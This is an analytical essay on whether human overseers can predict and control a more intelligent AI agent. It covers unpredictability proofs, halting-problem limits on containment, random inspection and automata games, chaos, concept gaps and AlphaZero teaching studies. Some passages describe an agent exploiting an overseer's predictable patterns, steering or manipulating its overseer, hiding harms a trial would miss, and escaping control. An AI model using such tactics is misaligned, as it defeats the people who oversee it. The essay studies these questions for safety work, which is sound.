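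A goal can be a summary of how an agent behaves, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because rabbits eat them. Using such a goal to predict behaviour is circular. A goal can also be something the agent learned in training, but developers may be wrong about what it learned. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to like red floors, and may paint more floors red if given paint. Finally, a goal can be something that engineers write directly into the system. Knowing such a goal would solve the prediction problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no prospect of writing one into the kind of system that developers now train.

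The objection about circularity is too strong. A summary of what rabbits have eaten so far is a decent guide to what they will eat tomorrow, and people predict each other this way all the time. But such a summary may fail in circumstances unlike those it came from, as it does with the robot and the paint. So an overseer can predict outcomes from an agent's past behaviour, but with least confidence in situations new to the agent, such as its first real chance to escape control.

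### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

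Step 2 is sound for a person who predicts by unaided thought, finishes in time to act and has the same options as the agent. The argument has problems with other kinds of predictor. A novice sitting beside a grandmaster who whispers each move before playing it can predict every move and could copy them all in another game, but has not become a grandmaster. Developers could similarly run an exact copy of an agent in a simulation before letting the original act. If the copy received the same inputs, and the developers fixed any random choices in advance, they would predict the original's decisions perfectly. Step 2 still holds in this case, but step 3 fails because the developers would be relying on the agent's intelligence rather than their own. This method does not contradict any definition, but it takes a lot of computation and requires a simulation that the copy can't tell from the real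 thing and can't escape.

Step 3 also depends on what "smart" means. It holds under Legg and Hutter's definition, because two agents that would make the same decisions in every environment get the same score. It can fail under Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently an agent acquires skills. Someone could match every decision after a lifetime of study and still be far less intelligent than an agent that learned to make them in an afternoon.

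The proof still shows that no unaided person can correctly predict every decision of an agent smarter than every person. Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts may do better than chance, since he defines unpredictability as the inability to predict actions "precisely and consistently". A person could therefore predict 99 decisions in 100 without contradicting the proof. Yampolskiy also suggests that surprise, measured by how far an observation shifts the predictor's beliefs, is proportional to the difference in intelligence. This would be very useful to an overseer if true, but he offers it only as a simple heuristic.

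He also cites unpredictability as one reason AI can never be completely safe, but that conclusion needs the further premise that some of the unpredicted actions are dangerous. Deep Blue's moves, for example, were unpredictable but not dangerous, since everyone knew they would be chess moves.

Yampolskiy himself collects examples of what people might predict about a superintelligence. Bostrom expected it to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and expected competing superintelligences to follow the ordinary logic of economics. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed working out what the laws of physics exclude. Mathematical work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld also supports the idea that broad predictions can be possible. They studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple local rules, including some whose detailed behaviour nobody can work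 out faster than by running them. They found that a coarser description, one that ignores small-scale detail, can still be predictable. Whether an agent's behaviour allows a useful coarse description depends partly on whether the agent benefits from breaking it, a problem that doesn't arise with cellular automata.

### Small domains and rich ones

Whether an overseer can list an agent's options in advance depends on the setting as well as on the agent. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if its overseer can't conceive of all the strategies it might use. In noughts and crosses, an overseer can easily conceive of them all. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, most of which are reflections or rotations of others. Humans can learn to play the game perfectly, so as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a perfect opponent, such as a superintelligence,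 can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

A domain is rich if it has too many options for the overseer to search and no known rules that would let the overseer exclude the dangerous ones. Chess has too many options for human players to search, but its rules still exclude many outcomes. For example, White cannot get a third bishop without promoting a pawn.

But every game is played in the physical world, where a player can also distract the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. Arbital describes a program that plays noughts and crosses and uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that any claim to have confined an agent to a small domain assumes that the agent affects the world only through its official outputs. Engineers can make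 this assumption more plausible with shielding, limited hardware and narrow communication channels, but they can't prove it from the rules of the game.

An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter than its overseer, because in a rich space of options it may search a part that people find hard to think about. This seems to explain many of the surprises that programmers report from quite stupid optimising programs. So surprise alone is poor evidence of superior intelligence, and even an overseer that is smarter than the agent can't assume that it has the better list of options. In the strong form of uncontainability, the overseer would not recognise a winning strategy even after seeing it, but that has more to do with missing concepts than with prediction.

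### The halting problem

A different argument relies on the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will eventually stop or go on forever. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that ran the decider on itself and then did the opposite of what the decider predicted.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result against the idea of a perfect safety check. Suppose there were a procedure Harm(R, D) that could always decide whether running program R on input D would harm humans. Take any program T with any input I, and build a new program that does two things in order:

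1. Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. When that finishes, carry out an action that harms humans.

The new program harms humans if T stops on I, and otherwise never reaches the second step. Someone who used Harm to check the new program would therefore find out whether T stops on I. Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

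The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence, because the program in it has only two lines and no intelligence. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the same construction would rule out a general method for deciding whether a program behaves like a calculator, and people still build reliable calculators. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the proof to superintelligence only afterwards, by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program and must take inputs as complex as the state of the world. Under that assumption, checking the machine amounts to checking every program.

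Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dispute this assumption in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). An overseer only has to check one particular program, so it does not need a method that works for arbitrary programs. They compare this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easier to check, and they have already verified the implementation of an operating system this way. In principle, they could design an AI that never runs arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, but people mostly have reasons for what they calculate, which makes them somewhat predictable.

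How much the theorem matters also depends on what counts as successful containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. The strategy must therefore neither miss harmful behavior nor block harmless behavior. An overseer who cares more about harm than about lost output can use a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and run only programs marked "safe". Such a checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program if it is allowed to block some harmless ones, and the theorem does not rule it out. Alfonseca and colleagues also allow that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small positive number. They make a reasonable but unproven engineering judgment that formal verification is unlikely to help with a machine meant to tackle epidemics or poverty,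 because its techniques work only on restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling.

They also argue that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. They take Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result, to imply that no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent or harmful. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, builds a formal theory of machine traits and finds that Rice's theorem cannot settle such questions in general. Traits such as being contained or moral might still be undecidable, but someone would need to show this for each trait.

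Fox also argues that intelligent machines are physical devices and that, under current physics, no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. A machine that used quantum computers or black holes might compute faster, but it could not solve the halting problem. If so, a superintelligence, like its less intelligent controller, has no general method for predicting what arbitrary programs will do, and the halting problem cannot be the source of its advantage in prediction.

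Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the result shifts the burden of proof. They argue that developers have to demonstrate safety, and that language models with external storage can already simulate any Turing machine, so engineers have to show that highly intelligent systems can avoid this kind of universality. It is fair to ask for a demonstration, but it should address whether an agent's dangerous actions depend on arbitrary computations, since an agent could be universal without such a dependence. CSER accept that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, and describe this as a great potential source of risk.

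Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a second argument that is specific to intelligent agents. They assume that no intelligent agent can be certain of the result of its deliberation beforehand, since otherwise it would not need to deliberate. A workable safety predictor would have to be simpler than the agent it predicts, so a sufficiently intelligent agent could run the predictor on itself. The agent would then know the result before deliberating, which contradicts the assumption, so no such predictor can exist.

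The assumption is plausible for fine-grained choices and much less so for coarse ones. Someone reading a menu may not know whether they will order the pasta or the ratatouille, but they can be practically certain that they won't set fire to the restaurant. A safety predictor only needs to answer coarse questions like the second. Its predictions also don't need to be certain, although the argument assumes throughout that they do. The argument is most convincing for an agent that is seriously weighing whether to harm people, and the overseer of such an agent already has a more serious problem than predicting its choice.

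### The agent's predictions of its overseer

An overseer can guard against being predicted by choosing at random, a defence that does not depend on intelligence. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. Suppose the agent wants a match and shows heads with probability q, while the overseer flips a fair coin. The agent's chance of winning is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is one half whatever q is, so knowing more about the overseer's character, history or brain does not help. If the overseer instead shows heads 60% of the time, an agent that notices can show heads every time, win 60% of the rounds and gain a fifth of a penny per round on average.

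Inspections work in a similar way. An overseer who can check only one action in ten, and rolls dice to choose which, has a 10% chance of checking any given forbidden act, however well the agent understands the overseer. This works only if the agent can't see or influence the dice and the overseer can recognise a forbidden act when checking it. Random play lets a player break even on average in matching pennies because the game is fair, but in a game that favours the agent, it would only minimise the overseer's loss.

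Economists and mathematicians have used finite automata to study players who can't keep producing fresh random moves. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. An automaton that always shows heads needs one state, and one that alternates between heads and tails needs two. The number of states measures how complicated a strategy the machine can carry out. Each player may choose its automaton at random before the first round, but must then follow it forever.

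*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991; journal version 1993) shows that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the stronger player's automaton must be exponentially larger than the weaker player's before the stronger player profits. If the weaker player's automaton has n states and the stronger player's has n², n¹⁰ or any other polynomial in n, the stronger player's advantage approaches zero as n grows.

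The weaker player can defend itself by choosing a random list of n moves and repeating it. During one pass through the list, the opponent's behaviour depends only on the state it starts in and the moves it has seen since. For any one starting state, the chance that the opponent beats the random list by a worthwhile margin falls exponentially as n increases. The opponent has m possible starting states, so the chance that at least one of them does well is at most m times as large. Unless m also grows exponentially with n, this chance still goes to zero.

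*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) later located the threshold, showing that in matching pennies a player needs around 2^n states to predict an n-state opponent almost all the time. With 2.001^n states it wins nearly every round in the long run, and with 1.999^n it does almost as well. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) studies essentially the same game and shows that a single automaton needs about 2^n states to beat every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds. Up to a polynomial factor, that number is also enough. Ben-Porath's method required many more states because it worked through every possible opponent one at a time. Makarov's automaton uses the fact that, to keep winning, a player needs to know only how the opponent behaves when the opponent loses.

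The exponential number of states needed to exploit a list of n coin tosses gives the weaker side little protection, because each configuration of a computer's memory counts as a state. For n = 50, 2^n is about 10^15, but 50 bits of memory have that many configurations. An opponent with room to store the list therefore already has about enough states to exploit it, and a list of a million tosses takes up only 125 kilobytes. The theorems protect an overseer only as long as the agent can't store the overseer's pattern, and storing it is very easy for any present-day computer. They therefore give the overseer a reason to keep flipping the coin instead of repeating an old list.

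Secrecy matters even more. Makarov also considers an opponent whose automaton is completely known except for its starting state. Beating it takes at most n² states, or 2,500 when n is 50, and calculations for n up to 4 suggest that n states may be enough. The stronger player already knows the strategy and only has to work out which state the automaton is in. An agent that had read its overseer's procedures would be in much the same situation, unless those procedures called for fresh random choices.

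These models leave out a good deal. Ben-Porath limits the complexity of the strategies a player can carry out, but not how cleverly the player can choose one. The results concern averages over endless play, and Neyman and Spencer do not determine how long the stronger player takes to learn its opponent's pattern. An overseer who changed the pattern often enough might stay ahead. Both players also know all the available moves, so the games are not rich domains.

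Being predictable can also help the weaker side. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) matches a player limited to finite automata against one with unlimited rationality. The automata are "connected", which roughly means that the opponent cannot permanently shut the automaton out of any of its states. The rational player then has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever automaton it faces. In some games the weaker player can exploit this to "blackmail" the stronger.

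In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would most like the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. If one car runs on a program that can only go straight, and the other driver knows it, the other driver's best choice is to swerve, so the program wins because it is too simple to do anything else. Similarly, a rule that cuts an agent's power whenever the agent exceeds its budget, with no appeal, gives an agent that wants to keep running a reason to stay within the budget. A cleverer overseer who would listen to the agent's excuses might do worse.

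This depends on the two sides sharing an interest, as both drivers do in avoiding a crash. Gilboa and Samet show that in a zero-sum game, the rational player can push the automaton down to its security level, the best result it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. An overseer therefore benefits from being predictable about penalties the agent would rather avoid and unpredictable about where it will look. An agent that doesn't mind being shut down, or has found a way around the cut-off, has no reason to give in.

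### Limits on any predictor

Even a superintelligence cannot predict everything. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues that how well an agent predicts depends on how accurately it calculates, how fast it calculates, what it believed before seeing any data, and the data themselves. An agent that rewrites its own code can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. It has no sound way to improve its starting beliefs without evidence. Once it reaches those limits, it needs better hardware or more data, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall uses this to argue against Good's idea of runaway self-improvement. His argument gives an overseer a reason to watch an agent's access to data and machines, but it doesn't establish how far human predictors are from the same limits.

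Chaos sets a more definite limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecast eventually becomes worthless however good the forecaster is. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson give the example of weather in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. After about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than historical averages for the same place.

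Chaos limits how much intelligence can improve forecasts. If an error starts at size e and doubles every T days, it reaches an unacceptable size E after T × log₂(E/e) days. Making the first measurement a thousand times more precise therefore extends the forecast by about ten doubling times, and a million times more precise by only about twenty. Quantum uncertainty eventually prevents further gains in precision. Some things remain predictable, such as the long-run statistics of simple chaotic systems, though in more complicated systems these statistics may also change unpredictably.

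Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. The evidence is incomplete. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically, and nobody knows how much the chaos affects a person's choices. However, people already manipulate others successfully without being able to predict their exact thoughts.

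Readers of the essay replied that an agent does not have to predict a chaotic system far ahead to control it. A skilled pinball player can't foresee the ball's path for the next minute, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. Sensitivity to small influences can even help, since an agent that understands the system well enough can steer it with very small pushes. The agent would control its overseer as a thermostat controls temperature, through repeated corrections, so it would need to predict only as far ahead as its next chance to make one.

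One reader pointed out that such steering requires continuing contact. An agent that loses touch with a chaotic system also loses its influence over it, so if human minds are chaotic in the relevant way, a stay in the countryside might free someone from an AI's manipulation. The reader added that other controllers can correct the agent's pushes, and that they need much less intelligence to do so if they observe and act more often than the agent does. If so, an overseer can make itself harder to steer by limiting how often the agent observes and communicates with it, but these limits would also make the agent less useful.

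## Concepts the overseer lacks

An abstraction gap exists when an agent reasons with concepts that its overseer does not have or cannot use in the time available. The overseer can then know exactly what the agent is about to do and still not see why it would work.

Temperature is a good example of what such a concept does. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, each with its own position and velocity, yet a single number is enough to tell which way heat will flow when the air touches something else. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) lists features that developmental psychologists associate with abstraction, including finding what many experiences have in common, discarding other information and applying the result to new cases. Temperature fits this description, and it also helps people think of new plans. Someone who knows how the temperature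 of a gas depends on its pressure can think of cooling a room by compressing a gas outdoors, where it gives off heat, and letting it expand indoors, where it absorbs heat. There is no obvious way to come up with that plan knowing only that some things are hot and others cold.

An overseer may lack a concept in three ways. The concept may be unlearned, meaning the overseer could learn it from a teacher given enough time. It may be oversized, with too many parts for the overseer to consider together before a decision is due, though the overseer can sometimes slow the agent down enough to cope. Or it may be closed, which would put the overseer at a permanent disadvantage because no amount of teaching, time or equipment would let the overseer grasp it.

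### The air conditioner

Strong uncontainability means that the overseer would not recognise a winning strategy even when shown it. It arises when the agent uses facts that the overseer doesn't know. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to run cold river water over the surfaces of the rooms. But a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation and no working machine, would give them no reason to expect cold air.

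This person lacks concepts from physics, such as the relation between pressure and temperature and the fact that electricity can drive a compressor. People in the 11th century had much the same brains as people today, who can learn how air conditioners work. So the example illustrates a concept the person hasn't learned, and it doesn't support the stronger claim that people could never understand a superintelligent agent's plans. But learning the physics would take a long time. If the person had to approve or reject the sketch by evening, a concept they hadn't learned would be as much of an obstacle as one they could never learn.

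The example also depends on nobody switching the machine on. Once it is running, the householder can feel the cold air and approve of it without knowing any physics. An overseer who can't follow an agent's plan may likewise be able to try it on a small scale, but a trial tests only for the effects the overseer thinks to check. Engineers who adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 knew that these chemicals cooled well and, unlike the alternatives, neither burned nor poisoned people. Decades of successful cooling did not reveal that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which chemists worked out only in 1974. An agent that wanted to hide a harm would look for one that a trial would miss.

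Strong uncontainability varies between domains. Chemists can be confident that no mixture of reagents will turn lead into gold, whoever proposes it, because they know the relevant laws very well. Nobody knows human psychology that well, and new ways of influencing people still come as a surprise. Those who expect strong uncontainability to be widespread also argue that earlier generations had their own views about what was possible, and that ours is unlikely to be the first to know every physical law. This is a reasonable induction, but people were able to learn all the things that had surprised them in the past.

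### Whether any concept is closed to people

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no concept is closed to human understanding. The simplest argument for this is that a person with a pencil and enough paper and time can simulate any program. If the agent's thinking is a computation, a person could therefore work through every step of it.

This version proves very little about understanding. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word. Someone who did one operation a second without a break would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word, and might still have no idea what the numbers meant. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule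 book, without understanding the language.

A stronger argument that people could understand whatever a machine can is based on learning concepts rather than copying computations. People can define a new term using old ones, practise with it until they can treat it as a single item, and then use it to define further terms, with no fixed limit. They can therefore make a long explanation manageable by breaking it into small steps and compressing each group of steps once they have mastered it. Students learn calculus this way in a year or two, although mathematicians took centuries to develop it. An ant's nervous system might also be able to simulate any program if it had enough external memory, but nobody can teach an ant the concept of a computer, which people invented themselves. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". He thinks a machine could have more speed and memory, but people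 could add both with technology, so there would be nothing the machine could understand that they could not.

Many of his critics accept this and reply that it doesn't help an overseer much. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that people can hold only about four items in mind at once. Paper lets them store more items but not think about more of them together. Suppose a plan's safety depends on 20 yes-or-no factors, and every combination has to be considered separately. Checking the roughly one million combinations at one per second would take 12 days. With 40 factors it would take about 35,000 years. If a pattern summarised the safe combinations, someone who learned it could judge the plan quickly. The universality argument is therefore more convincing when an agent succeeds by finding a pattern than when it succeeds by keeping track of many details that don't simplify. Mathematicians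 already have some experience of the second kind of success, in machine-checked proofs that few people understand.

Even when there is a pattern to learn, an overseer who has five minutes to decide can't learn a concept that takes a doctoral student five years to master. The universality argument doesn't address this limit, because under it the learner can take as long as necessary.

Other critics doubt that people are universal learners at all. Most people would probably not invent quantum mechanics even if they never aged and had a computer, and many would struggle to learn it. If some people are universal learners and others are not, there should be a boundary between them, but nobody has found one. If universality is a matter of degree, an agent might have more of it than people do. Defenders can reply that slow learners lack only time, patience or memory, though it is unclear what observation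 would show this. A learner may also be universal only within a limited domain. For example, a system of numerals can express every whole number but have no way to write one half, and people who had only ever counted would not notice that anything was missing.

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known case for a concept that human minds can't form in a 1989 article, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. He thought human minds were closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection and observe brains, as objects in space, through the senses, but neither source gives access to both. McGinn argued that theories built from either source would never reach the property that links the two. He thought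 this property was natural and attributed the closure to the limits of evolved minds, which differ from species to species.

Deutsch regards claims of this kind as little better than appeals to the supernatural. That seems unfair to McGinn, who gives a specific reason why the human mind would fail to understand consciousness. But even if McGinn is right, an artificial agent might not do better, and people might still be able to understand the concepts it would need to escape control. Repeated failure to understand something is also weak evidence that people cannot understand it. If an agent kept succeeding by methods that nobody understood after decades of study, the concepts behind them might be beyond human understanding, or they might only be very large.

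It remains uncertain whether any concept is beyond human understanding. The argument for loss of control doesn't depend on this, because an oversized concept and a deadline are enough to stop an overseer from judging a particular decision. It matters much more for the remedies, because if the concepts are merely oversized, the overseer can gain something by allowing more time or giving the agent smaller decisions.

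### Natural abstractions

An overseer would have much less to learn if people already had most of the agent's concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has done most to develop, is that different learners in the same world tend to form the same concepts, because the world's structure makes some summaries more useful than others.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this for two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one reasoner can be sure that the other's variables contain enough information to recover its own, and find that its variable must meet two conditions. The first, "mediation", is that someone who knows the variable can learn nothing more about one part of the observations from another part. The second, "redundancy",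 is that each part alone is enough to work out the variable. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions, such as temperature for widely separated chunks of gas in equilibrium. Any chunk reveals the temperature, and for someone who knows the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about another.

To prove this, suppose the second reasoner explains the gas with some other variable that meets the mediation condition. Once that variable's value is fixed, the chunks are independent of one another, but each still gives the same temperature. Two independent quantities can be certain to match only if neither can vary, so the second reasoner's variable must determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents are guaranteed to be recoverable in this way. The second reasoner could use the full state of a single chunk as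 its variable, so a concept that is always recoverable must be recoverable from any one chunk. Both results still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

The theorem gives an overseer only limited reassurance. It assumes that both reasoners make the same predictions about the observations, but a more intelligent agent is likely to predict many things better than its overseer. If an overseer's concept is a natural latent, the agent's variables contain the information needed to recover it, but the agent may have other concepts that are not natural latents and that the overseer cannot recover. The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone could find it or calculate it in time.

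Chess provides evidence that humans and AI systems share some concepts. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives three possible reasons for this convergence: training may favour simple solutions, larger networks can represent more possibilities and so have more in common, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The second reason gives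 an overseer little reassurance, because a network that can represent more possibilities can also represent more concepts that people lack.

Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from the natural sciences. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, some of which took in strings of text and others three-dimensional coordinates. Models that were better at predicting the energy of materials had internal representations more like those of the best model. On molecules very different from their training data, however, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, so agreement between models can also be a sign that they all lack the relevant information.

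Apparent convergence between networks can also be a product of the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with a network's width even when there is no real relationship. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which gives more chances of a high score. The researchers corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that the two networks' representations no longer matched up, then counting only the similarity above the level this produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed about which items were close neighbours, but not about how far apart they were.

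*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result is too pessimistic, because the scores for overall structure depended on distances while the scores for neighbours did not. The paper instead joins all the items in each network's representation by the shortest possible set of links, and counts how many links two networks share. By this measure, more capable networks agreed more about overall structure too, even after the same correction. The trend weakened as the measure required the lengths of the links to match more closely. Networks therefore seem to be converging on which things are related, but much less on how closely they are related.

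An overseer also needs to know what an agent does with its concepts, and the evidence that models converge in this respect is weaker. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where its internal activity began to reveal whether it would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In every subject except mathematics, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, though the difference was negligible for common-sense questions. Untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864 when compared with one another, while trained models scored 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' design. Usama and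 Chang used one of the similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so their high figures are probably too high. The inflation does not obviously explain the drop between early and late layers, since the models and problems were the same.

They also found that deleting the internal information most closely linked to correct answers changed at most 5.5% of the models' predictions. So a familiar concept that an overseer finds inside an agent may have little effect on the agent's decisions.

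These studies make it likely that an overseer and an agent will group many things in similar ways, which is a useful start for communication, but they don't show that the two will reason alike. The studies mostly compare networks with one another rather than with people. Language models also learn from human writing, so they might pick up human concepts even if nothing in nature favoured those concepts. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games.

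### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The same program has also provided the most direct test of whether people can learn concepts that a machine discovered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They began by estimating the number of independent patterns in its internal activity. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's own games produced about 5% more of these patterns than positions from grandmasters' games. The measure is imprecise, but it suggests that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is absent from human play.

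To find individual concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker lines it had considered. They then searched for directions in the network's internal space along which the preferred line consistently scored higher, and treated each one as a candidate concept. To test whether a candidate was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remainder, because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived. Many of the others were already familiar or applied only to a single position, so a candidate's removal does not show that it was beyond human understanding.

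Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
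|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opposing king, so this apparent waste of time let AlphaZero give up its queen for two lesser pieces several moves later and come out ahead. Without the weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Grandmasters know that they can provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but they would not usually combine the two ideas like this. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for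 this concept had in common.

The gains are encouraging but uncertain. The experiment had only four players and no comparison group that practised with other material. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for people who already do so routinely. At best, the experiment shows that some of the best learners in the world could partly learn concepts that a machine had and they lacked, in a game with clear rules. The researchers had also selected the concepts for being teachable, and AlphaZero had no incentive to hide them. An overseer of a superintelligent agent could not count on any of these advantages.

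Schut and colleagues avoided having to describe the concepts by teaching them through examples, and they remark that a truly new concept may need a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed a way to coin one. They added a word to a language model and adjusted only the model's internal representation of that word, until using it in a request produced a certain kind of answer, such as a flattering or a very short one. Then they asked the model what the word meant. To check its explanation, they replaced the word in the request with the explanation and saw whether the model behaved the same way.

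Across seven simple concepts, the coined words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour, and the model's longer explanations produced 83%. One-word synonyms did much worse. One of them was "lack", which the model Gemma offered as a synonym for a word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini also gave much shorter replies to the same request, although no English speaker would understand "lack" in this sense. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". An overseer who read one in an explanation would misunderstand it without realising.

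People chose most of the concepts in these tests and already understood them. The study therefore shows that coined words can carry meaning between people and a model, but not that they can convey a concept people have never had. The closest case was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The smaller model learned to use that word, but someone can ask for such answers without knowing what makes them better.

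Many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which shows overseers the concepts in use if the account is faithful. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), the written reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This makes the model more opaque in Rost's terms, but it is not evidence that the model has concepts people could not understand.

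## Learning faster than the overseer

A learning-speed gap exists when an agent acquires new skills or knowledge in less time, or from less experience, than its overseer. An overseer who takes a month to master one of the agent's concepts gains little if the agent has built ten more on top of it by then. An agent can learn faster than a person by one of these measures and slower by the other. AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, playing about 44 million games against itself. A grandmaster who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. AlphaZero learned in far less time than any person, but it needed about 400 times as many games as the grandmaster.

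"Learning faster" can mean that an agent thinks faster, needs fewer examples, shares what one copy learns with all the others, or gets feedback from the world sooner. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes Bostrom's similar division of superintelligence into three kinds. Speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. This division leaves out the wait for feedback, which depends on the world as much as on the mind.

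### Thinking faster

Machines think much faster than people. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. In typing, only the choice of key counts as information, because pressing a key harder doesn't change the text. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. Each letter of English carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it fairly predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

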